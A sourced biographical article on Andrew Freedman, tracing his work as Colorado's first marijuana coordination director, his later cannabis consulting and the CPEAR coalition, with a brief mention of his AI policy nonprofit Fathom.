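# Andrew Freedman's career: from Colorado's marijuana director to head of the AI policy nonprofit Fathom

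## How did Freedman come to run Colorado's marijuana policy?

Andrew Freedman is an American lawyer who in 2014 became Colorado's first director of marijuana coordination, a post the press called "marijuana czar". That year, the first licensed stores in the United States to sell marijuana to any adult opened in the state. Freedman is now chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit he co-founded that promotes independent checking of AI systems. He was still its chief strategy officer in April 2025, when he appeared on a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS's *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew Freedman* (2025)).

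| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Law degree from Harvard; intern on John Hickenlooper's campaign for governor of Colorado |
| January 2011 to July 2013 | Chief of staff to Lieutenant Governor Joe Garcia |
| July to November 2013 | Director of Colorado Commits to Kids, a campaign for a school tax |
| Early 2014 to early 2017 | Director of marijuana coordination, governor's office |
| From January 2017 | Co-founder of Freedman and Koski, consultants to governments on marijuana |
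| Between that firm and Fathom | Executive director of CPEAR, a coalition on federal cannabis policy; partner at Forbes Tate Partners |
| From 2024 | Co-founder of Fathom; chief strategy officer, then chief executive |

Most of the Colorado dates come from the governor's office's January 2017 announcement of Freedman's departure, which I-70 Scout printed as *Colorado’s Director of Marijuana Coordination Andrew Freedman*. The source for his position at CPEAR is *The Big Questions Facing Federal Cannabis Legalization*, a podcast from the law firm Perkins Coie. Fathom (2024) announced its launch on July 23, 2024, with $25 million.

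Little in the first half of that table relates to marijuana. Freedman grew up in Denver and studied political science and philosophy at Tufts University in Massachusetts. He then spent a year abroad, teaching English in India, working on the staff of a peace camp in Israel and volunteering for a women's rights center in Thailand. When he finished Harvard Law School, he had a job waiting at a private firm in Washington that did not start for some months, and he considered spending them learning to surf in Australia. According to Governing's 2017 profile *For This Pot Guy, States Are His Biggest Customers*, his older brother persuaded him to work instead for Hickenlooper, a Democrat who was then mayor of Denver and running for governor.

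The internship turned into a career in state government. In a September 2016 interview, No Joe Schmo's *The Marijuana Czar of Colorado*, Freedman recalled that Garcia, Hickenlooper's running mate, asked him a few days before the election to stay on as chief of staff. In a podcast, *Ep234 Andrew Freedman*, he said the job began as a low-level position with a lieutenant governor who had few staff, and grew from there. The governor's office dated his hiring as chief of staff to January 2011, so any junior phase was short. In both versions, the office was small and a new graduate could rise quickly in it.

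### The early-childhood grant

Garcia was the administration's lead on education. According to a biography that CSIS published in 2025, Freedman's work there included establishing the state's Office of Early Childhood and securing a $45 million early-childhood grant from Race to the Top, a federal program in which states competed for education money by proposing reforms.

The sum is about right, but it combines two awards. Colorado won $29.9 million in 2012 and a $15 million supplement in July 2013, according to Rose Community Foundation, a Denver grantmaker that worked on the same issues. Freedman left that month. The grant was to pay for the office, a quality-rating system for licensed early-learning centers, training for teachers and a statewide assessment of children entering kindergarten. Governing's *Race to the Top Money Awarded to Colorado for Early Childhood Reforms* describes the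 new office as part of the state Department of Human Services, outside the lieutenant governor's staff.

Freedman very probably deserves some of the credit, but "secured" and "established" overstate a chief of staff's role. Colorado had already lost two Race to the Top competitions before the early-childhood round opened in 2011, and Garcia spoke for the new bid, as Chalkbeat's *Garcia upbeat on chances for R2T grant* (2011) reported that July. Garcia later credited the foundation with bringing in other leaders and funders. A chief of staff in a small office would normally do much of the drafting and follow-up for such a bid, and Freedman probably did. But he was working for an elected official who led the effort, outside funders helped, and another department housed the resulting office. When the governor's office summarized his service in 2017, it mentioned the chief-of-staff job but neither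 the grant nor the early-childhood office. That is weak evidence, since the announcement was mainly about marijuana, but it fits a shared achievement better than a personal one.

### Colorado Commits to Kids

In July 2013 Freedman left Garcia's office to direct the campaign for Amendment 66, a tax increase to fund schools. The legislature had passed a rewrite of the state's school-finance law, Senate Bill 213, that would take effect only if voters approved the money. According to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Tax Increase for Education, Amendment 66 (2013)*, the amendment would have replaced Colorado's flat income tax of 4.63 percent with a rate of 5 percent on the first $75,000 of taxable income and 5.9 percent above that. Someone with $50,000 of taxable income would have paid $185 more a year, and someone with $100,000 would have paid $595 more. The new rates were to raise $950 million in the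 first full year for preschool, full-day kindergarten, English-language learners and special education, among other things.

Civic, business and education groups designed this proposal, not Freedman. They had been drafting it for nearly two years, according to a campaign release published by the local politics blog Colorado Pols in *Colorado Commits to Kids Approved for Ballot as Amendment 66*. Freedman's job was to persuade voters to pass it, and he had little time. Hickenlooper opened the campaign in person on August 15, less than three months before the vote, as Colorado Pols' *Hickenlooper To Kick Off School Finance Campaign Thursday* (2013) had announced. Nearly 64 percent of voters had already rejected a tax increase for education in 2011.

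The campaign met its fundraising goal. The 2025 biography says it raised $11 million in three months, and the records roughly support this. State filings current on election day show $10.29 million raised and $9.42 million spent. *Amendment 66*, a May 2014 review by Rose Community Foundation, which had itself given $200,000, puts the final total above $11 million, against a goal of $10 million to $12 million. Its fundraising relied heavily on a few very large donors. Bloomberg Philanthropies, Bill and Melinda Gates and the National Education Association, a national teachers' union, gave about $1 million each. The campaign also had a sitting governor as its public face.

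Voters rejected the general tax for schools by 899,927 to 496,151, or 64.5 percent to 35.5 percent, according to the official count in the Colorado Secretary of State's *2013 State Ballot Information Booklet* (2013). (The foundation's review has 66 to 34, which is slightly off.) The campaign had spent about $19 for every yes vote. On the same ballot, voters approved Proposition AA, a set of taxes on retail marijuana, by almost the same margin, 902,181 to 479,992.

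Much of the defeat was outside a campaign director's control. No Republican legislator had voted for Senate Bill 213, and no prominent Republican endorsed the tax increase, the largest in Colorado's history. The foundation's review also cites a complicated measure, a short season, a federal government shutdown that autumn and the failed launch of the federal health-insurance website, which shook confidence in government generally. The state teachers' union was listed as a supporter and gave money, but it did not advocate vocally and was preparing to sue over tenure rules. Ujifusa (2013), in *Colorado Tax-Hike Defeat Scrambles School Finance Picture*, concluded that it is hard to win support for a complex change in school funding when it comes with a tax increase.

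The campaign was responsible for one failure, its misreading of the race. It told the foundation that its polls had shown a tight race up to the last weekend, but it lost by 29 points. It had faced little organized opposition that could explain so large a gap. The foundation later resolved to examine a campaign's capacity before giving to it, which suggests it thought it had not looked hard enough at this one.

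### A legal market and a federal ban

Freedman had no job after the campaign and expected to finally practice law. Legal marijuana sales in Colorado were weeks away. Voters had passed Amendment 64 in November 2012 with 55 percent of the vote. It let anyone aged 21 or over possess up to an ounce of marijuana and grow up to six plants, no more than three of them flowering, and it required the state to regulate the drug much as it regulates alcohol. Local governments could prohibit marijuana businesses. The legislature had to enact a wholesale tax, with the first $40 million a year going to school construction. Montrose County's *Constitutional Amendment 64* reproduces part of the ballot question.

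The drafters expected officials to delay, so they wrote deadlines into the constitution. The Department of Revenue had to adopt rules by July 1, 2013, and licensing procedures had to be in place by October 1. Legal sales began on January 1, 2014.

All of it remained a federal crime. A state can repeal its own penalties, but it cannot repeal the Controlled Substances Act, the federal law that bans marijuana. What made the Colorado market possible in practice was a Justice Department memo of August 2013, the Cole memo, which set out when federal prosecutors would hold back. They would leave a state's system alone if the state built "strong and effective" regulation that protected public health and safety. The bargain meant that administrative failure carried an unusual price. A badly run school program embarrasses a governor. A badly run marijuana program could have led Washington to shut the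 market down, a risk described by John Hudak, in *Colorado’s Rollout of Legal Marijuana Is Succeeding*, a July 2014 report for the Brookings Institution. (Hudak later co-founded Freedman's consulting firm, so his praise for the state's management deserves a little caution. His account of the law does not depend on it.)

Hickenlooper had opposed Amendment 64, but once it passed he announced that he would carry it out. In December 2012 he set up a 34-member task force that included legalization campaigners as well as opponents from the police and the medical field. The task force produced a report of nearly 200 pages in under three months, and the legislature turned many of its recommendations into law that spring.

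The task force could not run the system afterwards, and responsibility was spread across departments. The revenue department licensed the stores, but the change also affected agriculture, transportation, public health and the police. Freedman said that some ten departments had serious marijuana problems "and no one knew who was answering those issues". In a later interview, Westword's *Andrew Freedman on Legalization and His Time as Colorado’s Marijuana Czar*, he added that the post existed because Hickenlooper chose to take responsibility for the system, whereas most governors keep their distance from legalization because they have little to gain from it.

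On February 18, 2014, the governor asked for $190,000 and two staff positions to set up a coordinating office, a tiny part of a package of about $117 million. In *Governor's Proposal for Allocation of New State Resources*, the legislature's budget analysts (Ziegler, Bojilov and colleagues, 2014) advised lawmakers to reject the request. They argued that the office would coordinate a response to problems nobody had yet identified, and that voters had asked for marijuana to be treated like alcohol, for which Colorado had no policy office. They also noted that admissions for marijuana treatment were rising in Iowa even though it had a drug-control office.

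The Iowa comparison didn't address the governor's request, which was for someone to coordinate the departments, and the analysts themselves conceded that no agency was doing so. Their first objection was stronger in March 2014, when the stores had been open for ten weeks. Lawmakers created the office anyway. The statute, in Justia's *2016 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2016), charges it with planning, budgets, public education, data and the coordination of regulations "as directed by the governor". It gives the director no power to write rules or issue licenses, so whatever authority Freedman had came from speaking for Hickenlooper.

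### The offer

The governor's chief of staff approached Freedman, who at first said he was the wrong person. "I cared about education reform," he said in Boulder Weekly's *The captain of the ship* in early 2017. He was about 30 and had never been inside a marijuana-growing facility. This suited the governor's office, which wanted what Freedman called an "agnostic", someone neither side of the legalization fight could claim as its own.

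Freedman said in 2016 that his interviewers for the job "needed to know very little about my stance" on legalization. They asked how he thought of big government and whether he could handle difficult regulatory and legal problems. He described the work as a huge communications job and a huge budget job.

These accounts of the hiring rely on Freedman's own telling, and by 2017 he was marketing himself as a neutral consultant, so he had some reason to stress his neutrality. Still, his story fits the duties set by the legislature, which are nearly all administrative. It probably leaves out a simpler reason, which is that Hickenlooper already knew him. Though new to marijuana, Freedman had been an intern on the 2010 campaign, chief of staff to Hickenlooper's lieutenant governor, and director of the Amendment 66 tax campaign, which the governor had opened himself. Losing that campaign does not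 seem to have counted against him.

Sources disagree on when Freedman started. In the 2016 interview he said February 2014, and Hudak, writing months after the event, gave the same month. The governor's office said it hired him in January 2014. The biography in Freedman & Koski's *Rule-Making for Adult-Use Marijuana Policy Implementation* (2017), a submission to the state of Maine, puts the appointment in 2013. That seems unlikely, because his employer gave a later date and he was running the tax campaign until November 2013. He was most likely hired in January 2014 and started work in February, and the 2013 date is either a mistake or a reference to early talks. By the time he started, the first stores were already open, under rules that the task force, the legislature and the Department of Revenue had put together without him.

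## What did Colorado's director of marijuana coordination do, and did it work?

Freedman ran an office that could neither license a store nor fine one. Those powers belonged to the Marijuana Enforcement Division, part of the Department of Revenue. Freedman and McKinley, in *The Implementation of Amendments 20 & 64*, a set of slides from 2015, listed nine departments that the office worked with, including agriculture, education and transportation as well as revenue and public health. (J. Skyler McKinley was the deputy director.)

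Freedman worked mainly through meetings. According to Hudak, he brought the governor's policy staff together twice a month to go over marijuana problems, and Hickenlooper gathered the cabinet monthly. Many of the problems involved more than one department. For example, the revenue department wrote the packaging rules for edibles, but the health department had to worry about the children who ate them. Much of Freedman's job was deciding which questions to send up to the governor. Before the office existed, he told No Joe Schmo, "no one knew what to elevate". The office was in a basement, and he recalled the whole cabinet laughing when he gave his title at one meeting.

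He was also the governor's contact for federal officials, the press and other states. He said in Westword's *Colorado’s Andrew Freedman on Social Use* that by December 2016, after eight more states had voted for some form of legal marijuana, hundreds of small questions were coming in, such as whether to tag a plant as a seedling or a clone. He later called this ambassador's role the most important part of the job, Westword's *Reader* reported.

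Freedman publicly declined to argue for or against legalization. "My mission isn't to spread or stop legalization," he said in 2016, and he described his focus as public safety and public health. In its slides, his office put reducing marijuana use among young people first. His neutrality was useful because the state wanted police chiefs and marijuana sellers in the same working groups. But he was neutral only about whether to legalize, and when he spoke about how well Colorado was managing the change, he was defending his own work.

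The office also had a say in how the state spent marijuana taxes. Recreational buyers paid the ordinary 2.9 percent sales tax plus a special 10 percent sales tax, and the state took a 15 percent excise tax when a grower first sold or transferred the crop. The excise tax went first to school construction. The sales taxes went into a Marijuana Tax Cash Fund, and the office held that any spending from it needed "a direct nexus with marijuana legalization", which included regulation, drug treatment and youth prevention but not general state spending.

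Freedman and McKinley put tax receipts for 2014 at more than $63 million. The state public safety department's report *Impacts of Marijuana Legalization in Colorado, 2025* (Rosenthal and Reed, 2025) gave $56.1 million for that year, or $67.6 million with licenses and fees. The difference is probably due to accounting. Including licenses and fees, the total rose to $130.4 million in 2015 and $193.6 million in 2016, peaked at $423.5 million in 2021 and fell to $274.1 million in 2023.

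Freedman came to think the public expected too much of marijuana revenue. In a 2017 interview with Westword, he said the state had put $70 million into school construction against an estimated need of some $13 billion, and he called the revenue "a rounding error" for education, health care and transportation. He said it might even hold schools back, because other taxes are harder to raise when everyone thinks marijuana will solve the problem. Colorado voters had rejected his school tax and approved the marijuana taxes on the same day in 2013, though nothing shows that one result caused the other.

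### Edibles

The new market's first serious failure involved edibles, which are foods and sweets containing marijuana. State rules already defined a serving as 10 milligrams of THC, marijuana's main psychoactive substance, but CBS News reported that many buyers could not tell what a serving was. One chocolate bar could hold ten servings. Hudak watched a shop assistant explain to a couple that their brownie contained six, and wondered whether anyone would eat only a sixth of it. Edibles can also take 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, while smoked marijuana works quickly, so a beginner who feels nothing may eat more. The labels were unreliable too. The Denver Post had tested packages marked as 100 milligrams and found that some contained less than half a milligram and others nearly 150 milligrams.

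In March 2014 the state health department learned that a 19-year-old had died after eating a marijuana cookie. According to a police report, he ate one piece, as the sales clerk had directed, felt no effect, and ate the rest 30 to 60 minutes later. He then jumped from a hotel balcony. The autopsy listed marijuana intoxication as a contributing factor, according to *Marijuana Edibles Linked to Two Deaths, Increased ER Visits in Colorado* (2014). Children's Hospital Colorado treated eight children for marijuana intoxication in all of 2013 and eight more in the first few months of 2014.

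The revenue department set up a working group on potency and serving size, which began meeting in April. Ron Kammerzell, the department's senior director of enforcement, and Lewis Koski, who headed the Marijuana Enforcement Division, chaired it. At the first meeting, police chief Marco Vasquez asked the state to suspend all sales of edibles until it had settled the dosing question, and health experts wanted smaller servings, according to Food Safety News' *Colorado’s Marijuana Infused Food Manufacturers Slowing Calls for Reform* (2014). The state let sales continue and kept the 10-milligram serving, but tried to make each serving visible.

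That took more than three years:

- **May 2014.** Two new laws gave regulators until January 2016 to write further rules. Colorado General Assembly's *HB1366* (2014) called for a standard symbol on edibles. The other law dealt with how much edible product should count as an ounce of marijuana, the most a customer could buy at once.
- **August 1, 2014.** Regulators adopted emergency rules. A product with more than 10 milligrams of THC, up to the limit of 100, had to have marks that made it "intuitively obvious" how to break off a serving, Kammerzell said in SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Colorado Moves to Make Marijuana Edibles Safer After Mans Death*. Weaker products needed fewer potency tests, which gave companies a reason to make them. Manufacturers also had to put single servings in child-resistant packaging before shipping, a job they had previously left to the stores, The Cannabist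 reported.
- **November 1, 2014.** The August rules took effect, on the date given by Brangham (2014), in *Edible marijuana rules tightened in Colorado*.
- **October 1, 2016.** Manufacturers had to print a diamond with the letters THC on the package and on every 10-milligram serving of recreational edibles. Stores had until December 1 to clear unmarked stock. Product names could no longer include the word "candy", and 80 servings now counted as an ounce, according to The Cannabist.
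- **October 1, 2017.** Edibles could no longer have the shape of a person, an animal or a fruit, under Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 16-1436* (2016). Freedman had left by then. (In September 2016 he told No Joe Schmo that gummies couldn't look like bears, which was a year early.)

The symbol took so long partly because regulators postponed the part of the August 2014 rules on marking the food itself until they had a symbol to use, according to Ganjapreneur's *Colorado Introduces New Rules for Cannabis Edible Producers*. Still, no other state with legal marijuana had such a requirement when Colorado introduced it, according to paNOW's *Colorado gives marijuana candy a new look to avoid confusion*.

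Coordination failed badly once, on October 20, 2014, when the health department recommended banning all edibles except lozenges and tinctures (liquid drops). Larry Wolk, its chief medical officer, said it had considered "only the public health perspective". The proposal outraged the industry, and members of the working group raised legal objections because Amendment 64 had legalized marijuana in all forms. The department backed away the same day, according to CBS News' *Colorado Proposes Edible Pot Ban, Then Retreats*. Hickenlooper was in a close race for re-election, and Food Safety News' *Colorado Public Health Says Most Edible Marijuana Should Be Banned* (2014) observed that the proposal probably led many to wonder whether he was behind it. The governor had created Freedman's office to stop departments from surprising one another like this, so the episode counts against the office whether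 or not Freedman knew about the proposal beforehand.

Freedman drew a more favorable lesson from edibles. He told Westword that because so many interested parties had helped write the first rules, the state could "gather everybody back in the room" when those rules failed. Manufacturers had to destroy equipment they had just bought for millions of dollars, but he thought they accepted this because they felt heard. One manufacturer's response at least partly supports his view. The chocolate maker BlueKudu estimated that the 2016 rules cost it about $80,000, including 2,500 new molds, and its chief executive called this the cost of doing business.

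It is harder to say whether the rules made people safer. Calls to poison control about marijuana were roughly level from 2014 to 2017, according to Rosenthal and Reed, while recreational sales more than tripled, as one would expect if better packaging and clearer doses were helping. But calls then rose from 222 in 2017 to 310 in 2021, and 151 of the 2021 calls concerned children aged five or under, compared with 15 in 2012. Some of the increase may be because parents are more willing to call now that the drug is legal, but the rules clearly did not keep marijuana away from small children.

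### Pesticides, banking and home growing

Growers had no federal guidance on which pesticides were safe to use on marijuana because federal law still banned the crop. Officials put some products on hold, and the agriculture, health and revenue departments had to work out their own rules. This was a natural job for a coordinator. I-70 Scout's copy of the governor's announcement lists pesticides among the issues Freedman worked on but does not describe his contribution.

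Freedman could do much less about banking. Marijuana businesses had little access to banks and dealt largely in cash, which exposed them to robbery. In 2014 the legislature authorized financial cooperatives for the industry, but the cooperatives needed the Federal Reserve's approval, and Hudak found that most people doubted they would get it. In 2017 Freedman said there was still no clear way for the businesses to get a bank account.

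Colorado's constitution was an obstacle to regulating home growing, because Amendment 64 had protected the practice. Licensed growers had to tag every plant with a radio chip and film their premises. Freedman told No Joe Schmo that a company that reported losing plants in a fire had to show the state footage of it. The Marijuana Enforcement Division had no authority over home growers, so it could not impose these requirements on them. Michael Elliott of the Marijuana Industry Group told Hudak that the black market had moved into home growing. Elliott's members competed with home growers, but the police shared his concern. Freedman later said that almost all the murders associated with legalization had occurred in the unregulated market.

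Illegal trade appears to have grown while he was in office. Police forces reported 286 seizures of Colorado marijuana bound for other states in 2012 and 768 in 2015, though reporting was voluntary. Organized-crime cases with a marijuana charge rose from 31 in 2012 to 119 in 2017. Both had dropped below their 2012 levels by the early 2020s. They may have fallen because Colorado tightened its limits on home growing, a change Freedman welcomed in 2017, or because legal stores had opened in many more states.

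The state was also short of data. A 2013 law had ordered a study of legalization's effects, and early findings appeared in *Marijuana Legalization in Colorado* (Reed, 2016) in March 2016, more than two years after the stores opened. Freedman admitted that Colorado had no baseline for driving while high. Schools had recorded suspensions for drugs in general, and didn't have a full year of separate marijuana figures until 2016–17. Freedman advised other states to spend a year training police officers and collecting data before sales begin.

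### Was the rollout a success?

The best-known praise for Freedman's office came from Hudak's Brookings report of July 31, 2014. Hudak spent a week in Denver visiting stores and a growing facility and interviewing officials, regulators, business people and others, some of whom had opposed legalization. He concluded that the rollout had largely succeeded, and credited Hickenlooper's leadership, the task force and working groups, the rebuilt enforcement division and Freedman's coordination. In Brookings' interview about the report, *Colorado’s Marijuana Legalization Rollout is a Success*, Hudak said there was "a real need for a coordinator" to identify problems and keep the agencies on the same page.

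Hudak used "success" to mean only that the state had built the system Amendment 64 required, even if legalization later turned out to be a bad policy. He imagined a law freeing every federal prisoner, which officials could carry out flawlessly with disastrous results. This definition made a verdict reasonable after seven months, because the stores had opened on time under working rules.

But the report is weak evidence about Freedman himself. He had been in the job for less than six months, and much of what Hudak praised predated the office. The task force finished in March 2013, and the legislature reorganized the enforcement division that May. Some of the witnesses, including Koski, who later became Freedman's business partner, were also judging their own work. Hudak did call the state's initial efforts on edibles "lacking", and he pointed out that tourists had a reason to choose edibles,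 the riskiest product, because they could not smoke in hotels or in public. He wanted the state to help define what counted as public use. In December 2016, Freedman still described that as mainly a local question.

Critics in public health thought the arrangement favored the industry. Food Safety News' *Letter From the Editor* (2014) complained that the health department had become just another "stakeholder" consulted by the revenue department, and that Amendment 64 barred any rule that made running a marijuana business "unreasonably impracticable". Freedman did not write the amendment and could not change it, but the complaint about the health department is closer to his job. Westword (2014) reported that Smart Colorado, a group opposed to wider availability of marijuana, welcomed the proposed ban on most edibles. The quick retreat from that proposal in October 2014 suggests that the working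 groups were unlikely to give health officials anything the industry would not accept.

Rosenthal and Reed's figures give a longer view:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| High school students who used marijuana in the past 30 days | 19.7% (2013) | 19.4% (2017), 13.3% (2021) |
| High school students who drank alcohol in the past 30 days | 31.0% (2013) | 28.7% (2017), 23.6% (2021) |
| Adults who used marijuana in the past 30 days | 13.6% (2014) | 19% (2022) |
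| Drug-tested drivers in fatal crashes with a cannabinoid in their blood | 16% (2013) | 29% (2022) |
| Emergency visits with a marijuana billing code, per 100,000 visits | 1,171 (2018, the peak) | 672 (2021) |
| Marijuana arrests | 13,225 (2012) | 2,235 (2022) |

Teenage marijuana use matters most here because reducing it was the office's first priority. Use stayed flat through Freedman's term, without the surge opponents had feared or the reduction he wanted. It fell in 2021, four years after he left, to 13.6 percent according to the report's summary or 13.3 percent according to its appendix. Drinking and vaping also fell in that survey, during the pandemic, so marijuana policy probably had little to do with the drop.

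The driving figures may overstate impairment, because a blood test can detect a cannabinoid in a driver who is not impaired. The State Patrol's citations for impaired driving of all kinds fell by 21 percent between 2014 and 2022. Hospital figures from before and after October 2015 are hard to compare because billing codes changed that month. Rosenthal and Reed warn against attributing changes like these to legalization alone, and it would be even less safe to attribute them to Freedman's small office.

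Some effects came from legalization itself and would have happened without a coordinator. Arrests fell sharply because possession was no longer a crime for adults, and legal sales brought in tax revenue. Adult use probably rose partly because marijuana became easy to buy, though people may also have become more willing to admit to it.

The office can claim some credit for how the state handled its mistakes. Colorado found out within months that its rules on edibles were failing, and it rewrote them without a court fight or a federal crackdown. The enforcement division wrote the new rules and the legislature set deadlines, so Freedman's part was to keep the departments talking and the governor involved. That probably helped, but nobody can say how much. In 2017 he also acknowledged a failure of his own, saying the state had been so intent on getting a regulatory system running that its discussions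 of social equity were "pretty limited". In 2022, police were still arresting Black Coloradans for marijuana at about 2.4 times the rate for white residents.

### The office closes

The governor's office announced Freedman's departure on January 5, 2017. In its November 2016 budget request, it had already proposed closing his office at the end of the fiscal year, in June 2017. The announcement said that Freedman's office was meant to help launch the legal system and that the departments would handle the long-term work. Westword later wrote that his office closed at the end of 2016, but the official schedule is more reliable. Mark Bolton, the governor's senior deputy legal counsel, took over as the contact for marijuana issues while keeping his legal duties, and Freedman stayed on part time to help with the handover.

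## What did Freedman do in cannabis policy after leaving office?

On the day the governor's office announced his departure, Freedman announced his new business, Freedman and Koski, which would advise governments that had to carry out marijuana legalization. His partners were Lewis Koski, a former head of Colorado's Marijuana Enforcement Division, and John Hudak, the Brookings researcher who had praised the state's rollout in 2014. A later speaker biography, *Andrew Freedman*, wrongly dates the launch to January 2016. Denverite's *Colorado’s marijuana regulators are switching to private industry* and The Cannabist (2017) both reported it as news in January 2017.

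Koski had planned to stay at the Department of Revenue for a while, without handling marijuana matters, but he resigned four days after the announcement. Freedman kept working part time for the governor for four months while the firm was already under way. According to Governing, he spent that time on bills to limit home growing, after four earlier attempts had failed. Colorado had let people with a doctor's note grow up to 99 plants at home. The new laws cut the limit to 12, allowed local exemptions, and gave local police $6 million a year to find illegal growers.

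Other Colorado regulators had already left to advise the marijuana industry, at least three of them within about three months of the first sales. Luis Toro of the watchdog group Colorado Ethics Watch said such moves were less an ethics problem than a policy one, because agencies can become ineffective if their staff can earn more in private industry. Freedman responded that his firm would work for governments and that he had no plans to work with businesses. Hickenlooper, whose office had taken calls from more than 25 states asking for guidance, encouraged him to start the firm.

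A 2018 conference biography, OPHA Fall Forum's *Andrew Freedman*, cites the Brookings finding that Freedman's work helped Colorado succeed. It does not mention that Hudak, who wrote the Brookings finding, had become Freedman's business partner.

### Advice for sale

The firm worked from Freedman's condo in a converted Denver church and used his living room as its conference room. In June 2017 a reporter from Governing watched the partners meet David Sutton, who had known Freedman in elementary school and wanted him on the board of a company developing medical marijuana products. They turned Sutton down, as they did anyone who made money from growing or selling marijuana. Freedman described the partners as "the technocrats who make it happen" in states that had chosen legalization, and neither would say how he had voted on Amendment 64.

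In its first five months the firm won contracts with Florida, Ohio and Los Angeles County. Its July 2017 response to Maine is the clearest account of what it offered these clients. Maine's voters had legalized marijuana, and officials had issued a request for information seeking advice on the rules. The request carried no contract, but the firm ended most of its answers with an "action plan" describing what it would do if hired.

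Freedman & Koski told Maine that it was "agnostic on legalization" and did not accept licensed marijuana businesses as clients. It named current government clients in Florida, Ohio and California, where the client was probably Los Angeles County. It separately listed Canada and Massachusetts among the governments the partners had advised while still Colorado officials, by sharing planning documents, data and lessons learned. The Boston Globe had reported in December 2016 that Freedman was a contender for a regulatory post or paid consulting work in Massachusetts, but the report doesn't show that he got a contract there.

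Much of the advice drew on Colorado's mistakes. The firm urged Maine to plan medical marijuana, recreational marijuana and home growing as one system. It recommended restricting large unlicensed growing but giving people who had been growing for decades, legally or not, a way to get licenses, because shutting them out would alienate patients and the people who grew for them. The firm noted that Colorado's regulated market had captured over 70 percent of demand in its first few years, while Washington State's had captured only 30 percent because Washington had high taxes and had left medical marijuana unregulated. It expected Maine to reach more than 90 percent within five years if the state set reasonable taxes and limited unlicensed growing, which was optimistic given that even Colorado had not done so well.

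The firm wanted Maine to decide first what its marijuana tax money was for. It cited experts who favored starting with a fairly low rate, to undercut illegal sellers, and raising it later. It also suggested paying start-up costs out of the general budget and repaying them from marijuana taxes. Colorado had waited for the tax money, so it couldn't pay for public-awareness campaigns until eight months after legal sales began.

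The firm also thought Maine needed to change its driving law. The state treated any THC in a driver's blood or urine as proof of driving while high, although traces can remain in a regular user for weeks after the effects wear off. The firm warned that juries might refuse to convict. Colorado's law presumed impairment at five nanograms of THC per milliliter of blood, but drivers could present evidence against this.

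On other questions, the firm mostly proposed ways to find answers. It recommended separate public working groups on packaging, advertising, serving sizes and potency, and admitted that there was too little research on potency to guide the state. This was sensible given how little was known. Beau Kilmer, a drug policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Governing that nobody yet knew the best way to regulate and tax marijuana, and that much depended on a government's values and tolerance for risk. This also means that "technocrats" could not be fully neutral, because a state that wants to eliminate the illegal market needs different taxes from one that wants to discourage use.

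The response oversold the partners' record in places. It said they had been "successful in providing banking services" through community banks, although Freedman was saying that same year that marijuana businesses had no clear way to get an account. It was more convincing in describing Colorado's test for pesticides, which had to be safe on leafy greens, safe to eat, safe to smoke and usable in any amount. That left mainly soaps and oils. When the state began seizing plants, growers threatened to sue.

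Maine eventually hired Freedman and Koski after two rounds of bidding against BOTEC Analysis. In December 2018 the state conditionally chose BOTEC to write its rules, but it withdrew the award when Freedman and Koski appealed the scoring of the bids. Freedman and Koski won the second round, for $189,000 according to Maine Public (2019), and BOTEC appealed. The state signed with Freedman and Koski on March 22, 2019, and announced four weeks later that BOTEC would review the rules, according to the Maine Office of Marijuana Policy (2019). That April, Maine released 73 pages of draft rules that the firm had developed, according to Cannabis Business Executive's *Maine releases draft rules for its recreational marijuana market* (2019). The rules still needed a public hearing and the legislature's approval.

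BOTEC had earlier written to the Portland Press Herald to deny that its 2017 response to Maine was an attack on the two men. It wrote that it had "nothing but respect" for them and that they had skillfully carried out a Colorado law they had not designed. This is better evidence of their reputation than Hudak's report, because BOTEC was competing with them for the same work.

Rhode Island also hired Freedman to help it prepare for possible legalization. Cannabis Business Times' *Rhode Island Enlists Former Colorado Marijuana Czar to Help Implement Legal Cannabis* quotes him describing the job as mostly "boring, technical nerdy stuff."

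In January 2017 Freedman said the firm had no plans to work with businesses, but by 2018 the conference biography listed "private businesses" among those it worked with. These may not have been marijuana companies. A podcast note, Glover Law's *Colorado's First Marijuana Czar (Interview w/ Andrew Freedman)*, says he had recently announced a venture capital fund focused on cannabis. If it went ahead, the fund would have given him a financial interest in the industry's growth.

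### CPEAR and its funders

Freedman next turned to federal law, joining Forbes Tate Partners, a Washington lobbying and public-affairs firm, and becoming executive director of the Coalition for Cannabis Policy, Education, and Regulation (CPEAR). Cannabinoid Clinical's *Andrew Freedman, J.D*, a biography written while he held both jobs, lists him as a senior vice president at Forbes Tate, so he probably became a partner later.

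CPEAR went public in March 2021, on the premise that federal legalization was inevitable and that what remained to settle was how to do it, according to Cannabis Business Executive's *New cannabis coalition wants to influence how — not if — weed is legalized* (2021). Its launch release, the Coalition for Cannabis Policy, Education, and Regulation's *New Coalition*, lists seven business and association members:

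- Altria Client Services, part of the company that owns Marlboro
- the alcohol companies Constellation Brands and Molson Coors
- Brink's, a security company
- two trade groups for convenience stores and their distributors
- a trade group for insurance brokers

Some of CPEAR's members already had money in marijuana. Altria was a major investor in the Canadian producer Cronos, and Constellation had put nearly $4 billion into another, Canopy Growth, according to MJBizDaily's *New marijuana group, including tobacco and alcohol firms, pushes for reform*. Molson Coors sold cannabis-infused drinks. Tobacco Tactics, a website that monitors the tobacco industry, also lists Reynolds, another cigarette maker, as a past or present member. Members were to fund CPEAR's research, advocacy and education campaigns, according to Boulder Weekly's *Getting legalization ‘right’*.

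Many reformers were appalled. Kassandra Frederique, who led the Drug Policy Alliance, a longtime campaigner for legalization, said CPEAR's backers had an "abysmal track record of using predatory tactics". In MJBizDaily's *Activist groups criticize new tobacco, alcohol-funded cannabis coalition*, she added that alcohol and tobacco companies often target the same communities of color that suffered most from the marijuana ban. A group of advocates later wrote to Congress that such companies would have too much influence over national rules and put profit before the public, according to Marijuana Moment's *Advocates urge Congress to reject alcohol model for marijuana regulations* (2022).

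Freedman defended the coalition by arguing that legalization was coming anyway, and that CPEAR brought academics, doctors, public safety officials and social equity groups into the debate along with the companies. The coalition could also point to its proposals, including those in a paper Freedman edited on small and minority-owned businesses. The paper cited a 2017 survey in which fewer than 5 percent of marijuana business owners were Black, and called for access to capital, fair licensing and rules that small companies could afford to follow. It also acknowledged the fear that trade between states would let large companies crowd out small ones.

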